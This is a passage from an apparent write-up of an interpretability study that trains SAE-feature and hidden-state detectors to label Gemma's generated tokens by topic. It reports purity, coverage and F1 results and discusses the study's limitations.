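To test the detectors during generation, they had Gemma answer 1,000 prompts, each asking about one or more of the topics. These answers had no labels for individual tokens. The researchers therefore measured purity, the share of tokens that a detector assigned to a topic the prompt had asked about. They also measured full coverage, the share of answers in which every requested topic received at least a tenth of the tokens. The ranges below cover the three detectors on the larger Gemma model:

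| Input to the detector | F1 on finished texts (%) | Purity during generation (%) | Full coverage during generation (%) | Detector parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active features overall | 87–92 | 69–90 | 34–69 | 1.4–3.6 |
| Features chosen with topic labels (F-statistic) | 95–96 | 90–96 | 77–82 | 1.4–3.6 |
| Each token's strongest features | 92–97 | 94–95 | 73–80 | 15–43 |
| Raw hidden states | 95–98 | 88–95 | 81–86 | 8–21 |

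With well-chosen features, the detectors transferred from finished texts to generation. Prompts asked about 2.65 topics on average, so labelling tokens at random would give a purity of roughly 38 percent. However, a detector's input can also include the prompt, so it could score well by picking a requested topic and making little use of the answer. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because the convolutional network still reached a purity of 90 percent or more with these features, even though its window usually excludes the prompt in long answers.

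Coverage was much lower during generation than on the conversations written for training. On those conversations, even the detectors using the most active features found every topic 95 to 99 percent of the time. Mallagundla and Patel attribute most of the drop to Gemma, which often skipped topics when a prompt asked for several. That is plausible, since coverage was near 100 percent for prompts with one topic and 34 to 62 percent for prompts with four. Without labels, though, nobody can tell how often the detector missed a topic that Gemma did cover.

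Detectors using SAE features were no more accurate than detectors using raw states, which agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' results for probes. SAE features did make smaller detectors possible when the researchers selected a fixed set of 1,500 features. The study did not test a simpler way of reducing the raw states to 1,500 numbers, so the reduction in size may not depend on the SAE.

All three detectors use only past tokens, so the study doesn't measure how much this restriction reduces accuracy. The loss is probably largest just after a change of topic. A quarter of the multi-topic conversations change topic without a connecting phrase, and the first few words may fit both topics. A detector with access to the whole text could use the following sentence to label those words, even though each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. Training the same detector with and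 without later tokens, and comparing errors near topic changes, would measure the loss. It would also show how much accuracy a monitor could gain by waiting a few tokens before it assigns a label.
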